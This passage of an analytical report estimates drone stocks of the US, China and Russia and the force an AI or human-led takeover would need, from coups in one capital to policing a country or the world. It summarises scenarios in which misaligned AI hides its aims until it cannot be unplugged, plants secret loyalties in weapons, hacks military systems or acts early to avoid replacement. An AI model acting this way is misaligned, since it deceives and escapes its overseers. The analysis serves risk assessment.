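Output would then rise. Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, according to Euromaidan Press, so its plan for 2026 was almost a ninefold increase in three years. If the United States matched that growth from 300,000 a year, it would be making 2.6 million a year by the third year of a war. But Ukraine could buy Chinese parts throughout, and the United States couldn't in a war against China. China could convert some of its civilian production within months and would have most of the parts at home.

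The stock would still stay low while the fighting lasted. If the United States built 2.6 million drones a year and each spent a month in storage before use, it would hold about 220,000, barely a third of the peacetime stock it started with. The stock would peak after a ceasefire, reaching 2.8 million if the factories ran for one more year. Those drones would also be newer and more standardised than a peacetime army's, and many would still be with units rather than locked in depots. At least as far as stocks are concerned, the risk of a takeover therefore looks higher in the year after a great-power war than in the war's later stages.

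### If AI and robots run the factories

These projections assume that people build the drones. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could speed up physical production enormously, in stages. First, AI would direct human workers. Later, robot factories would build more robot factories without human labour, and eventually manufacturing would work at the scale of atoms.

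*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) gives the most concrete estimate of the middle stage. It uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. At present, building a second factory is often pointless because nobody is available to work in it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If robots can do the work, industry can make its own workers, and output can go into more factories and robots. Binder calculates that such an economy could double its physical output about once a year with 2017 production methods.

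Binder estimates a doubling time of well under two years, even after accounting for the time it takes to build factories. Growth would start much more slowly because there are few robots today and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Total output would take several years to double at first, and electricity generation about four. Raw materials seem to be a smaller constraint. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even much more expensive minerals wouldn't slow growth greatly, and oil is the only resource that Binder expects to run seriously short.

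The model is less convincing about particular products because its tables cover broad industries. They don't show that a new infrared-detector factory takes years to get working, or that an army won't use a fuze without 18 months of testing. Governments could waive some testing rules, and plentiful AI engineers would help shorten the other delays. But drone production might well grow more slowly than the wider economy for the first few years.

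If American deliveries are at the central figure of 300,000 in 2035 and then double every year, they reach 4.8 million in 2039. With a two-year life, the stock in December 2039 is 7.2 million, the same as in the high case. If deliveries double only every two years, the stock is about two million, twice the central figure for stock. Growth this fast would therefore raise the 2039 stock greatly if it began by the mid-2030s, but it would hardly affect the 2030 stock.

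It is very uncertain when automated industry might begin to grow quickly. Binder thinks nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Given how fast AI has been improving, there is perhaps a one in three chance that by 2039 automated industry will be growing quickly enough to push at least one country past its high case, so the high figures for that year are not a ceiling.

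For cheap drones, however, automation may matter more for replacing the people who prepare them for use than for increasing factory output. China could already build several million a year if its leaders wanted them. If one soldier can unpack, charge, arm and position 100 drones a day (a guess), getting a million ready in ten days takes 1,000 soldiers. In Binder's model, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. A few thousand of those robots could do the soldiers' job, which would sharply raise the usable share of the stock even if the stock didn't grow.

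Faster growth could also leave the three countries much further apart. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses why an authoritarian state might have an advantage in the industrial race, and might win it even if it lost the race to build the most capable AI. China starts with far more drone factories and most of the parts, so it would need a smaller lead than the United States to end up with most of the world's drones.

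## Finding what takeover scenarios assume about military force

The number of drones a takeover would need depends on what they are supposed to do. A hundred thousand usable drones might be far more than a plot against one government would require, but far too few to police a large country for years. Four works describe AI takeovers in enough detail to compare, and they give weapons very different roles. The few figures they contain for weapons or robots are story details, not estimates of the minimum a takeover would need.

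### Four scenarios

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, considers AIs that are no smarter than people but extremely numerous. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10^30 computer operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year, over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces.

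Weapons matter at two points in his account, though he gives no numbers for them. The AIs first need a "headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. He thinks they could defend it fairly easily if they already operate many military drones. Later they need enough force to defeat everyone else, which they might get by building military equipment, taking control of other people's, or developing something like a biological weapon. Until then they mostly behave well, much as a population that is ready to revolt avoids hopeless early attacks.

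*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings. In the one where the United States keeps racing China, a misaligned AI could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, but it waits because people could probably still "pull the plug". It spends the next two years making itself indispensable. By the end of 2028, special economic zones in the two countries are making a million robots a month. Both countries build large numbers of new weapons, including insect-sized drones, until their AIs arrange a peace deal that secretly serves the AIs. In mid-2030, biological weapons kill almost everyone, and drones kill the few survivors. The scenario doesn't give the number of drones.

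A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that continued, production would reach 12 million a year in about spring 2030. With the ten-month doubling time Epoch AI gives for four-legged robots, it would get there in about 2033. The story is between one and five years ahead of these trends. That is conceivable, because the story's factories have superintelligent managers and make many kinds of robot, whereas Epoch AI assumes ordinary people run everything.

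Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 saying they don't know when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human mental work) will arrive. Their single most likely date had been 2027, and their median forecasts were somewhat later. The later an AI became dangerous, the more weapons would probably already be in service.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story about an AI called Sable. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that humanity will turn to it for cures. This plan doesn't require an army. Yudkowsky and Soares present the plot as one possibility rather than a prediction.

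Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mostly about people who use AI to take power. It describes four ways to do so with military AI. Three depend on autonomous weapons that the armed forces already use. A leader could have the weapons built to obey one person, a developer could hide a secret loyalty in them, or somebody could hack them. In the fourth, the plotters rapidly and secretly build their own weapons. Existing stocks therefore matter much more in this paper than in the other three works.

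Forethought doesn't say how many weapons a plotter would need. In one of its illustrative stories, a company's robots build an army of tiny drones to remove key officials, and "thousands" of drones then patrol the capital. Forethought also notes that past coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

### The view that existing stocks hardly matter

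Yudkowsky and Soares's story and *AI 2027* both suggest that a very capable AI would have little use for today's drones, because it would choose the method most likely to succeed and could have better machines built to its own designs. Even if the factories in *AI 2027* stayed at a million robots a month from the end of 2028 until the takeover, they would build 18 million. That is more than six times the central estimate for the three powers' expendable drones in 2030, so it would make little difference whether the armies had started with one million drones or three million.

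The main difficulty is physical work. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that until an AI has exotic technology, it can do research in the real world only through slow and unreliable human hands. It would also need people for maintenance, so an AI that killed everyone too early would soon lose its electricity and chips. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI 2027* proposes testing whether an AI could avoid this by asking if 500 robots could make more than 500 new ones, along with the factory and its machines, before they wear out. If they make fewer, the robot population shrinks and the AI still needs people.

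People who hold this view reply that an AI can get humans to do physical work for it in ordinary ways. Karnofsky lists hiring, deception, threats and honest promises of better treatment later. The AI in *AI 2027* uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct construction workers, who come willingly because the pay is high. The shortage of robots may also end sooner than their present clumsiness suggests. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a dialogue between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, Cotra argues that humanoid robots are probably limited more by their brains than by their bodies. In that case, better AI would make existing robots much more useful.

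This reply is convincing for an AI that people trust and that can wait, but weaker for one that has to act soon, perhaps because its developers are about to replace it or have noticed that something is wrong. That AI would have to use the weapons and robots that already existed. Large stocks could therefore make an early attempt possible, even if they wouldn't affect an attempt by an AI that could wait.

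### The view that a small force is enough

Forethought's remark about battalions fits the historical record. A battalion usually has 500 to 1,000 soldiers, so a few battalions would be perhaps 1,500 to 3,000. In South Korea in 1961, about 3,500 soldiers brought Park Chung-hee to power when the country's army had roughly 600,000. In Ghana in 1966, about 600 soldiers started the coup that removed Kwame Nkrumah.

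Such small numbers can work because most officers want to avoid fighting their colleagues and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. If plotters hold the capital and the broadcasting stations and announce that the coup has succeeded, even units that dislike them may stay in barracks. In *Seizing Power*, which Forethought cites, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that the contest to shape these expectations decides most coups led from the top of an army.

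Failed coups support the same explanation. In Spain in 1981, about 200 civil guards captured the parliament with nearly the whole government inside, but the plot collapsed after the king went on television to oppose it. In Turkey in 2016, the military later counted 8,651 personnel on the plotters' side, about 1.5 percent of the armed forces, which was more soldiers and a larger share than in South Korea. But the president reached the public by video call within hours, and crowds and loyal units resisted. Plotters with a few thousand soldiers can succeed, but they often fail. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and about as many attempts failed in those years.

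AI could improve those odds. A plotter with much better hacking ability than anyone else could break into military communications and make success look certain. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, it could tell them all at once that the coup had already won. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, extends the argument to cyberattacks. It argues that as such hacking skill spreads, fewer people will be needed to cause serious political disruption, and that a small group with good timing doesn't need overwhelming force. The post is about digital infrastructure, and its argument doesn't depend on any particular number of weapons.

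This reasoning depends on other officers accepting the new ruler. Many who can imagine taking orders from a general would presumably refuse to take them from a machine, or from a technology executive with a private army of drones, and units that would have sat out an ordinary coup might fight. Most of the successful coups were also in countries with weak institutions. Forethought itself says that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

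There are two good answers to this. An AI can work through a president or a general instead of appearing in public. And many of the plotters who worry Forethought most are heads of state and senior officers, who already have the right to give orders. Software could also switch off rival autonomous weapons, which is more reliable than bluffing their owners. So the small-force view seems sound for a coup with a human leader, but it is doubtful for an AI that openly declares itself in charge, because nobody knows how an army would react.

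### The view that holding power takes mass

None of the four works argues this at length, though Karnofsky comes closest when he writes that the AIs' goal is to have enough machines to defeat the rest of humanity combined. The idea comes mainly from research on occupations and civil wars. On this view, a surprise attack can capture a capital, but lasting control requires large enough forces to keep a patrol in every town, since each patrol can only stop people from organising, hiding weapons or cutting power lines where it is.

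On February 1, 2021, for example, Myanmar's army arrested the country's elected leaders in a single morning with almost no fighting. Within three years it had lost much of the country to armed resistance. It still had aircraft, artillery and the capital, but it was too small, or too unpopular, to hold everything it had taken.

The strongest argument against this view is that AI could make a population's cooperation unnecessary. A government needs obedient people partly because they pay its taxes, staff its offices and keep the electricity running. Forethought argues that if AI systems and robots did this work, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing. AI could also search every phone call and camera feed for signs of resistance, a job that once took huge numbers of informers. In the scenarios that end in extinction, the takeover doesn't require governing the population.

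But a ruler who replaces workers needs a very large number of robots to do their jobs, so mass is still necessary, in the workforce instead of the army. Surveillance can find opponents but can't arrest them, and people who are no use to the economy can still damage it. The mass view therefore seems right for any takeover that leaves a large and hostile population alive, until robots can run most of the economy. It is little help in estimating how many weapons a takeover requires in its first few days.

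### Whether an AI could or would try

Current systems fall well short of what these scenarios require. Forethought says that all of its risk factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and that military systems at that time were not autonomous or common enough for a coup to be possible by hacking them. AI has improved a great deal since then, but armed forces have moved more slowly, and probably very few of their drones can act without a human operator.

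Sable also has abilities that AI models lacked in 2025. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes for a video version of the story, gives the example of reasoning in raw numbers instead of words, which would make the AI's plans much harder for people to read. The notes call such abilities plausible within a few years.

Karnofsky deliberately leaves motive aside and asks only what would happen if AIs did turn on humanity. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous goals come from training that rewards success at difficult tasks much more consistently than it rewards honesty. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this one specific hypothesis and say that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have. Kraus (2025) similarly argues, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, that Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on unsettled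 questions.

These doubts apply much less to human plotters. People attempted more than 400 coups between 1950 and 2010, so some people would want to use autonomous weapons to seize power. For the next several years, these weapons seem more likely to be used in a coup by the people who control them than in a war started by an AI, although the gap should narrow as AI systems run more of the economy and the military.

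### RAND's test of extinction

In May 2025 the American think tank RAND published a report on whether AI could kill all humans. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, explains the result in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

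Vermeer's team thinks that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world. The team considered engineered diseases and extremely powerful greenhouse gases plausible extinction threats, but immensely difficult to use. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to reach and kill more than 99 percent of those survivors, many of them in communities that had cut themselves off.

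The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win human help and stay hidden for long enough, and the ability to keep operating once society had collapsed. It would need access to a few dangerous systems to kill most of humanity this way, and machines that could travel, work and repair one another for years to kill the rest. Drones that fly 20 km and explode would help very little with that second task.

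Extinction is also much harder to achieve than takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors rarely kill everyone. They show enough strength to make the other side give up, and can then do what they like at their own pace. Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. By its count the bombing killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country.

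The general point is right, but the ratio is a misleading guide to force. By the time of the raid, German troops had been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, and the Dutch surrendered partly because the German air force could do the same to other cities. Germany then occupied the country for five years. The example shows that a government may give up after few people have died, but the force behind the threat was far larger than the one that carried out the raid.

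RAND's result is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the capability a takeover would need. Anything that could cause extinction could also end most governments, but a takeover might need only a small fraction of that capability. Similarly, according to The Sociable, RAND concluded that even where extinction was unlikely, AI could cause enormous damage if people gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

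### The jobs a force might do

The scenarios and the historical cases involve at least seven jobs. The table shows roughly how long each job lasts and what the number of machines would depend on.

| Job | Where it appears | Likely duration | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting computers and factories from shutdown | Karnofsky | Weeks to years | How many sites there are, and how much damage the other side will accept to destroy them |
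| Seizing the centre of government | Forethought; most past coups | Hours to days | The size of the capital's garrison and the number of places to hold |
| Keeping other forces out of the fight | Forethought; most past coups | Days | How many units believe the coup has won, and how many weapons software can disable |
| Defeating an army that fights back | Karnofsky | Weeks to years | The size of that army, and how fast each side replaces its losses |
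| Controlling a population | Forethought, in one story; Myanmar | Years | The number of inhabitants and how many of them resist |
| Replacing human workers | *AI 2027*; RAND's fourth requirement | Indefinitely | How much of the economy has to keep running |
| Reaching survivors after a catastrophe | *AI 2027*; RAND's disease scenario | Months to years | How many people survive and how scattered they are |

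Expendable drones are most useful for seizing a capital and for fighting an army. Reusable machines are suited to controlling a population because they can threaten people without attacking them. Replacing workers requires general-purpose robots, which don't appear in any count of weapons.

Plotters may also have to do more than one of these jobs at short notice. If other units don't believe that a coup has succeeded, plotters who brought only enough machines to seize the capital need enough to fight an army. If they win, they still have to control the population, without the one-way drones they used in the fighting.

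## Setting the numbers at which such forces would matter

On the central estimates, the three powers would have about 280,000 usable drones between them in 2030 if their forces were on alert. Whether that is many or few depends on whether a plotter wants to tip the balance of a coup in one capital, beat or deter an army, control a country's population, or control the world's. Past coups, the war in Ukraine and studies of occupations give a rough estimate of the drones needed for each. These estimates are accurate to within about a factor of ten at best, so small differences between them are not meaningful.

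### A coup in one capital

The 1966 coup in Ghana took about 600 soldiers, and the 1961 coup in South Korea took about 3,500. Nobody seems to have attempted a coup with drones yet, so any estimate of how many machines it takes to replace a soldier is a guess. A drone can threaten people or destroy a vehicle, but it can't guard a prisoner or win over a wavering colonel. If replacing each soldier takes one to ten machines, a coup would take 600 to 35,000 machines. A central figure of 5,000 is about eight times the low end of that range and a seventh of the high end.

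At a usable share of 0.1, a power needs a stock of 50,000 drones to have 5,000 usable ones. The central estimates of all three powers' stocks in 2030 are well above that. At today's much lower usable shares, the United States has perhaps 70 usable drones, China 950 and Russia 1,800, so China and Russia are already above the Ghanaian figure.

These are national totals, but a coup would need its drones near the capital, because most of them fly no more than 20 km. If a twentieth of a country's usable drones happened to be within range of the capital, the country would need 100,000 usable drones to have 5,000 there, and therefore a stock of a million. The threshold is much lower for plotters who already hold office, because a president or general can order units to move and a hacker usually can't.

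The figure of 5,000 machines also holds only if the police keep working and most people stay at home. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, warned that a force sent to restore order loses credibility unless it quickly gets the capital under visible control, which takes large numbers from the start. He was writing about foreign interventions, but the Turkish plotters of 2016 had a similar problem once crowds came out. A city of five million would need 11,500 officers at the ordinary American ratio of police to inhabitants, and a force of 100,000 at the ratio Britain used in Northern Ireland.

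### Strikes against an army

If an army fights back, the size of the stock depends on how many successful strikes the attacker needs:

*required stock = successful strikes needed ÷ (usable share × hits per mission)*

Suppose the attacker needs 50,000 hits, can use only a tenth of its drones, and averages 0.45 hits per mission, as Ukraine did in April 2026. Every 1,000 drones then yield 100 usable ones and 45 hits, so the attacker needs a stock of about 1.1 million. This assumes that each mission uses up one drone and that there is no resupply.

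| Successful strikes needed | Stock if usable share is 0.01 | Stock if usable share is 0.1 | Stock if usable share is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.1 million | 110,000 | 37,000 |
| 50,000 | 11 million | 1.1 million | 370,000 |
| 500,000 | 110 million | 11 million | 3.7 million |

For a large war, 50,000 hits is not many. Ukraine was hitting more than 6,600 targets a day in July, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. At that rate, 50,000 hits would have taken about eight days, and at October's record pace they would have taken six.

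Most of those targets were not soldiers. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces struck 50,266 Russian soldiers from September to November. The branch's commander compared the monthly losses to about 50 battalions. The branch flew 435,700 strike missions in those three months, many of them against vehicles and equipment. An attacker repeating the whole effort with a usable share of 0.1 would need a stock of about 4.4 million drones.

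Even that did not stop the Russian army, because Russia keeps recruiting. Ukraine's general staff estimates total Russian casualties since the invasion began at about 1.66 million. An army whose government has just fallen might give up after far fewer casualties, and many countries have armies of under 50,000 people. So 50,000 strikes seems a reasonable figure for the number needed to break a small army, or to convince a larger one that resistance will bring heavy losses. It is much too low to destroy the army of a great power determined to fight.

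### How far to trust the hit rate

The figure of 0.45 already accounts for defences, because a mission counts as a miss when a Russian jammer or gun stops the Ukrainian drone. Multiplying it by an interception rate would count the defences twice. The figure reflects Russia's defences after more than four years of practice, and drones would probably do better against an army with few jammers.

April's missions also include some reconnaissance flights, which can't score hits. There are probably too few of them to matter, since the rate for the Unmanned Systems Forces' strike missions alone is 0.43.

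The rate could be too high if some failed missions are missing from the count. In February a deputy defence minister said that Mission Control, the system in which Ukrainian units log their drone missions, showed all the effective missions but not yet all the ineffective ones (Ukrinform, *Mission Control system records more than 2,800 strikes per day*). The ministry expected to finish the rollout within a month and a half, just before April's count, so that count may still have missed some failures.

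A newer figure suggests a much lower rate. Troops logged 1.8 million mission results in September, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). Ukraine was making about 230,000 hits a month around then, or only 0.13 per logged result. Many of the results presumably come from reconnaissance, interception or supply missions, and one mission may produce several results. But if 0.13 were the right rate for strikes, 50,000 of them would require a stock of 3.8 million instead of 1.1 million.

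Weather matters too. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces struck 437 soldiers on November 13, when Russian troops attacked in fog, down from 688 the day before. That is a drop of more than a third with roughly the same drones and crews.

One adjustment favours the attacker, because an AI that flew its own drones would have no pilots for defenders to target. Targeting pilots is a regular way of stopping drone attacks. In April, Ukraine suppressed more than 7,700 positions of Russian drone pilots, according to UNN.

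Range limits how many of these weapons could be used in one place. If 1.1 million short-range drones were spread evenly over a large country, only a small fraction would be within reach of any one battle. Once the fighting has lasted a few weeks, resupply matters just as much. An attacker without factories would have to win before its drones ran out, but one that held factories like Ukraine's, which probably make about 580,000 drones a month, could rebuild a stock of 1.1 million in two months.

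### Long-range drones and interception

Long-range drones avoid the range problem, but they may be in the air for hours, which gives defenders time to shoot them down. Ukraine's interception rate fell from 98 percent in February 2025 to as low as 80 percent that October, according to the trade site Unmanned Airspace. Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *Ukraine claims near-90% air-defense success in March as attacks increase* that the rate had recovered to nearly 90 percent in March 2026, even though attacks were growing.

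The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation that tracks the air war, reports that Russia launched 6,583 long-range drones in April. Ukraine stopped 89 percent of them, 722 got through, and Russia hit 595 targets, or one for every 11 drones launched. Many of the drones were decoys, though. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted only 3,065 strike drones among the 5,131 that Russia launched in December. If the mix was the same in April, Russia hit one target for every six or seven strike drones.

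Bigger raids did not overwhelm the defences. In the large waves of June 15, July 2 and July 6, Ukraine stopped 93 to 96 percent of the drones, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

Faster drones have been more of a problem. Katola (2026) reported in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* that jet-powered models can cut the time mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Russia launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Ukraine's interception rate slipped to 86.6 percent in July, even though Russia launched fewer long-range drones that month than in any other since August 2025 except January, according to *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

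At the start of September 2026, Ukraine was stopping 90 to 95 percent of propeller-driven drones but only about 60 percent of jet-powered ones, according to an air force spokesman cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026). He counted over 2,800 jet-powered drones in August, far more than the 530 that Myronyshena reported, so the two counts probably cover different models. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) put the rate for jet-powered drones at 55 percent later in September.

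By October, Ukraine's rate of shooting down jet-powered Shaheds had risen to 66 percent, compared with 89 percent for ordinary Shaheds, according to Ukrinform's *Ефективність збиття реактивних «Шахедів» у жовтні становила 66%* (2026). Russia used 6,473 drones of the Shahed family that month, and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, or 75 percent. For the two rates to average 75 percent, about 60 percent of the drones must have been jet-powered.

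If 82 percent of the drones that get through hit something, as in April, a jet drone averages about 0.28 hits per launch and an ordinary Shahed about 0.09. Replacing ordinary drones with the same number of jet drones would therefore give an attacker about as many hits as tripling the number of ordinary drones.

Surprise could matter more than either. About 2,000 American long-range drones might be usable in peacetime in 2035. Against defences as good as Ukraine's, about 180 of 2,000 ordinary drones would hit their targets, compared with about 560 of 2,000 jet-powered ones. If nobody stopped any of them, more than 1,600 of the 2,000 would hit. Most countries are much closer to having no drone defences than to having Ukraine's.

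Large countries may never be able to cover all their territory with air defences. In September Ukrainian drones reached a city roughly 3,000 km inside Russia, and the Institute for the Study of War, in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 9, 2026* (2026), took this as evidence that Russia's air defences are inadequate for so large an area. In attacks this deep, a few long-range drones can matter more than thousands that can't reach the target.

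### Interceptors and counter-drone purchases

Ukraine flew nearly 55 percent more interceptor drone missions in March 2026 than in February, and by May its interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones, according to Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi. They link this to the fall in Russian launches over the following months. When Russia switched to jet-powered drones, Ukraine needed new interceptors, and by late September only the first of these was moving towards mass production. Mass-producing one interceptor model may therefore give a defender an advantage for only a few months.

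Shooting down small drones is much less effective. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counts 408,000 Russian drones hit in just under ten months of 2026, including nearly 248,000 fixed-wing drones, over 35,000 Shahed types and about 125,000 multirotors, the category that includes FPV drones. If Russia is making five million short-range attack drones a year, it made about four million in that time, and the multirotors hit equal about 3 percent of that number. Ukraine neutralised more than 43,000 tactical drones in October, slightly above the year's monthly average, according to UNN's *Силы обороны Украины за октябрь уничтожили более 8 тысяч воздушных целей* (2026). Jamming stops far more small drones than interceptors do, as long as the drones depend on radio links.

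The United States is buying defences faster than attack drones, at least for the Middle East. Seapower lists 24,000 counter-drone systems for Central Command this year, far more than the number of attack drones delivered there and close to the 30,000 usable drones that the whole American military might have in 2030. These counts are not directly comparable, because a sensor stops nothing by itself while a jammer can stop many drones. Systems in the Middle East would not help against a coup in Washington, but a country that can buy 24,000 of them for one region in a year could defend its own capital fairly quickly if it chose to.

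China is training both to attack with drone swarms and to defend against them. In January state television showed a Chinese navy unit practising against several waves of attack drones, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*. It also showed a test in which one soldier was said to control a swarm of more than 200. The state arms maker NORINCO advertises a truck-mounted microwave weapon, the Hurricane 3000, with a range of 3 km against small drones. If the advertised range is accurate, one truck covers 28 square kilometres, and a city of 1,000 square kilometres would need at least 36 of them. A country could afford enough trucks to protect its capital, but not enough to cover its whole territory.

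Software also runs many of these defences. An attacker who took control of them along with the drones could switch them off or use them against loyal forces, which would lower the threshold.

### Controlling a country's population

The usual measure for occupations is the force ratio, the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. Quinlivan collected historical examples, and the table applies his ratios to a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, and to a world of 8.2 billion.

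| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 | For 340 million people | For the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| American constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 750,000 | 18 million |
| Police in the United States, 1993 | 2.3 | 780,000 | 19 million |
| Indian Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 1.9 million | 47 million |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 2.2 million | 54 million |
| Malaya in 1952; Northern Ireland | 20 | 6.8 million | 164 million |

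The bottom row has become a rule of thumb. The US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual of 2006 described 20 per 1,000 as a figure often considered the minimum. Quinlivan, however, called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and noted that not all of them ended in success. He also described having enough troops as necessary but not sufficient.

The evidence behind the rule is thin. Quinlivan based his conclusions on just 13 cases, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016). In 2011 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule on 171 campaigns since the First World War. Governments with more troops per inhabitant tended to do somewhat better, but he found no reliable threshold, at 20 per 1,000 or anywhere else. Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, reviewed the research and came to a similar view. Studies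 generally agree that more troops help, but have not settled how many are needed.

Some researchers count troops against insurgents instead. In 83 cases since the Second World War, governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won, according to the Dupuy Institute, though some won with far fewer. That ratio would mean 3.4 million troops if one American in 1,000 took up arms, or 340,000 if one in 10,000 did. Quinlivan doubted this approach because most of the force in such campaigns guards the population and has to grow with it. Northern Ireland supports that view. Britain kept around 32,000 soldiers and police there for more than 25 years, although the IRA had only a few hundred active members for much of that time.

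6.8 million is a fair planning figure for a hostile country of 340 million, but it is not a threshold for success. Anything from under a million to ten million is defensible, depending mostly on how many people resist. A popular ruler might need no more than the existing police. AI surveillance could also reduce the number.

### Why drones don't replace police one for one

These ratios count people, who can stand at a post for hours. If a small one-way drone flies for 25 minutes, keeping one over a single post around the clock takes about 58 new drones every day (1,440 minutes ÷ 25).

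Rechargeable drones do far better:

*drones per post = (flight time + recharge time) ÷ flight time*

If a drone flies for 25 minutes and takes 50 minutes to recharge, each post needs three drones (75 ÷ 25), with one flying while the other two charge. That leaves no spares, and a person or machine has to plug the drones in and replace worn-out batteries.

Staffing a post around the clock takes about four people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40. All 6.8 million security personnel could therefore keep about 1.6 million posts staffed. Covering the same posts would take 4.9 million rechargeable drones, or 94 million one-way drones every day. The central estimate of the American stock for 2035 is 600,000 one-way drones, too few to put one at each post.

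The drones can only watch and threaten. They can't search a house, break up a fight or take a statement, so replacing about four people with three drones is a worse exchange than it looks. Police also do most of their work without force, and a drone fleet that can only watch or kill would probably create more resistance than it stopped.

Ground robots are better suited to the job. A robot that could do everything a police officer does, and worked 20 hours a day, would work as many hours as three and a half people. Two million of them would match 6.8 million personnel. No such robot exists yet. Farrell (2026) reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that Ukraine's ground robots completed over 30,000 missions in October. Few of the robots are armed. The central estimate for 2035 is 7,500 armed ground robots across all three powers, under half a percent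 of two million.

### Controlling the world

At 20 security personnel per 1,000 people, the world would need 164 million personnel. That is equivalent to about 117 million rechargeable drones or 47 million of the hypothetical robots. Even the high cases for 2039 add up to only 34 million drones, nearly all of them one-way.

Factories could close the gap faster than one would expect from these numbers. The fictional factories in *AI 2027* make a million robots a month, so they would need about four years to make 47 million, or a little over two if their output doubled every year. But an AI that needed those robots to take over would still have to survive the years before they were built.

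A ruler might also need far fewer forces if it worked through existing governments and police. In the early 1990s the United Nations had about 20,000 soldiers and police in Cambodia, only 2.2 per 1,000 inhabitants, partly because 60,000 Cambodian police did the everyday work under UN supervision. Quinlivan notes that the UN force had no plausible ability to coerce or control anyone by itself. It could operate because the warring parties had mostly agreed to let it in. An AI that ruled the world this way would need enough force to keep national governments obedient, which depends more on the ability to defeat armies than on policing streets.

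### Rival arsenals

An attacker who seized an arsenal would face the arsenals that nobody had seized. If the attacker had no human operators, it could use only the weapons that work without them, while a government that still commands its troops could use its whole stock.

On the central figures for 2030, an AI that seized every usable American drone would have 30,000. American troops would still have the other 270,000, but at the current rate of purchase only 45 percent of those, about 120,000, would have live warheads. That is four armed drones for each one the AI had taken. China would have 420,000 drones in total and Russia 2.1 million.

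The troops would need time to use their drones. A thousand pilots, each launching four a day, would take a week to launch 28,000. In the first hours of a coup, the AI could therefore have far more drones in action, but its advantage would shrink every day unless it had captured the depots or persuaded the troops not to fight.

Foreign arsenals are much less useful against a coup, because Chinese FPV drones can't reach Washington and foreign governments often recognise whoever ends up in charge. But they matter a great deal against a bid for world power. Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, according to internal Russian documents that President Zelensky cited and Zoria reported. If all of that went on drones at $100,000 each, it would buy 120,000. Zelensky has reasons to stress the threat, but even 60,000 would be more than twice the number of long-range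 drones the United States might hold in 2035.

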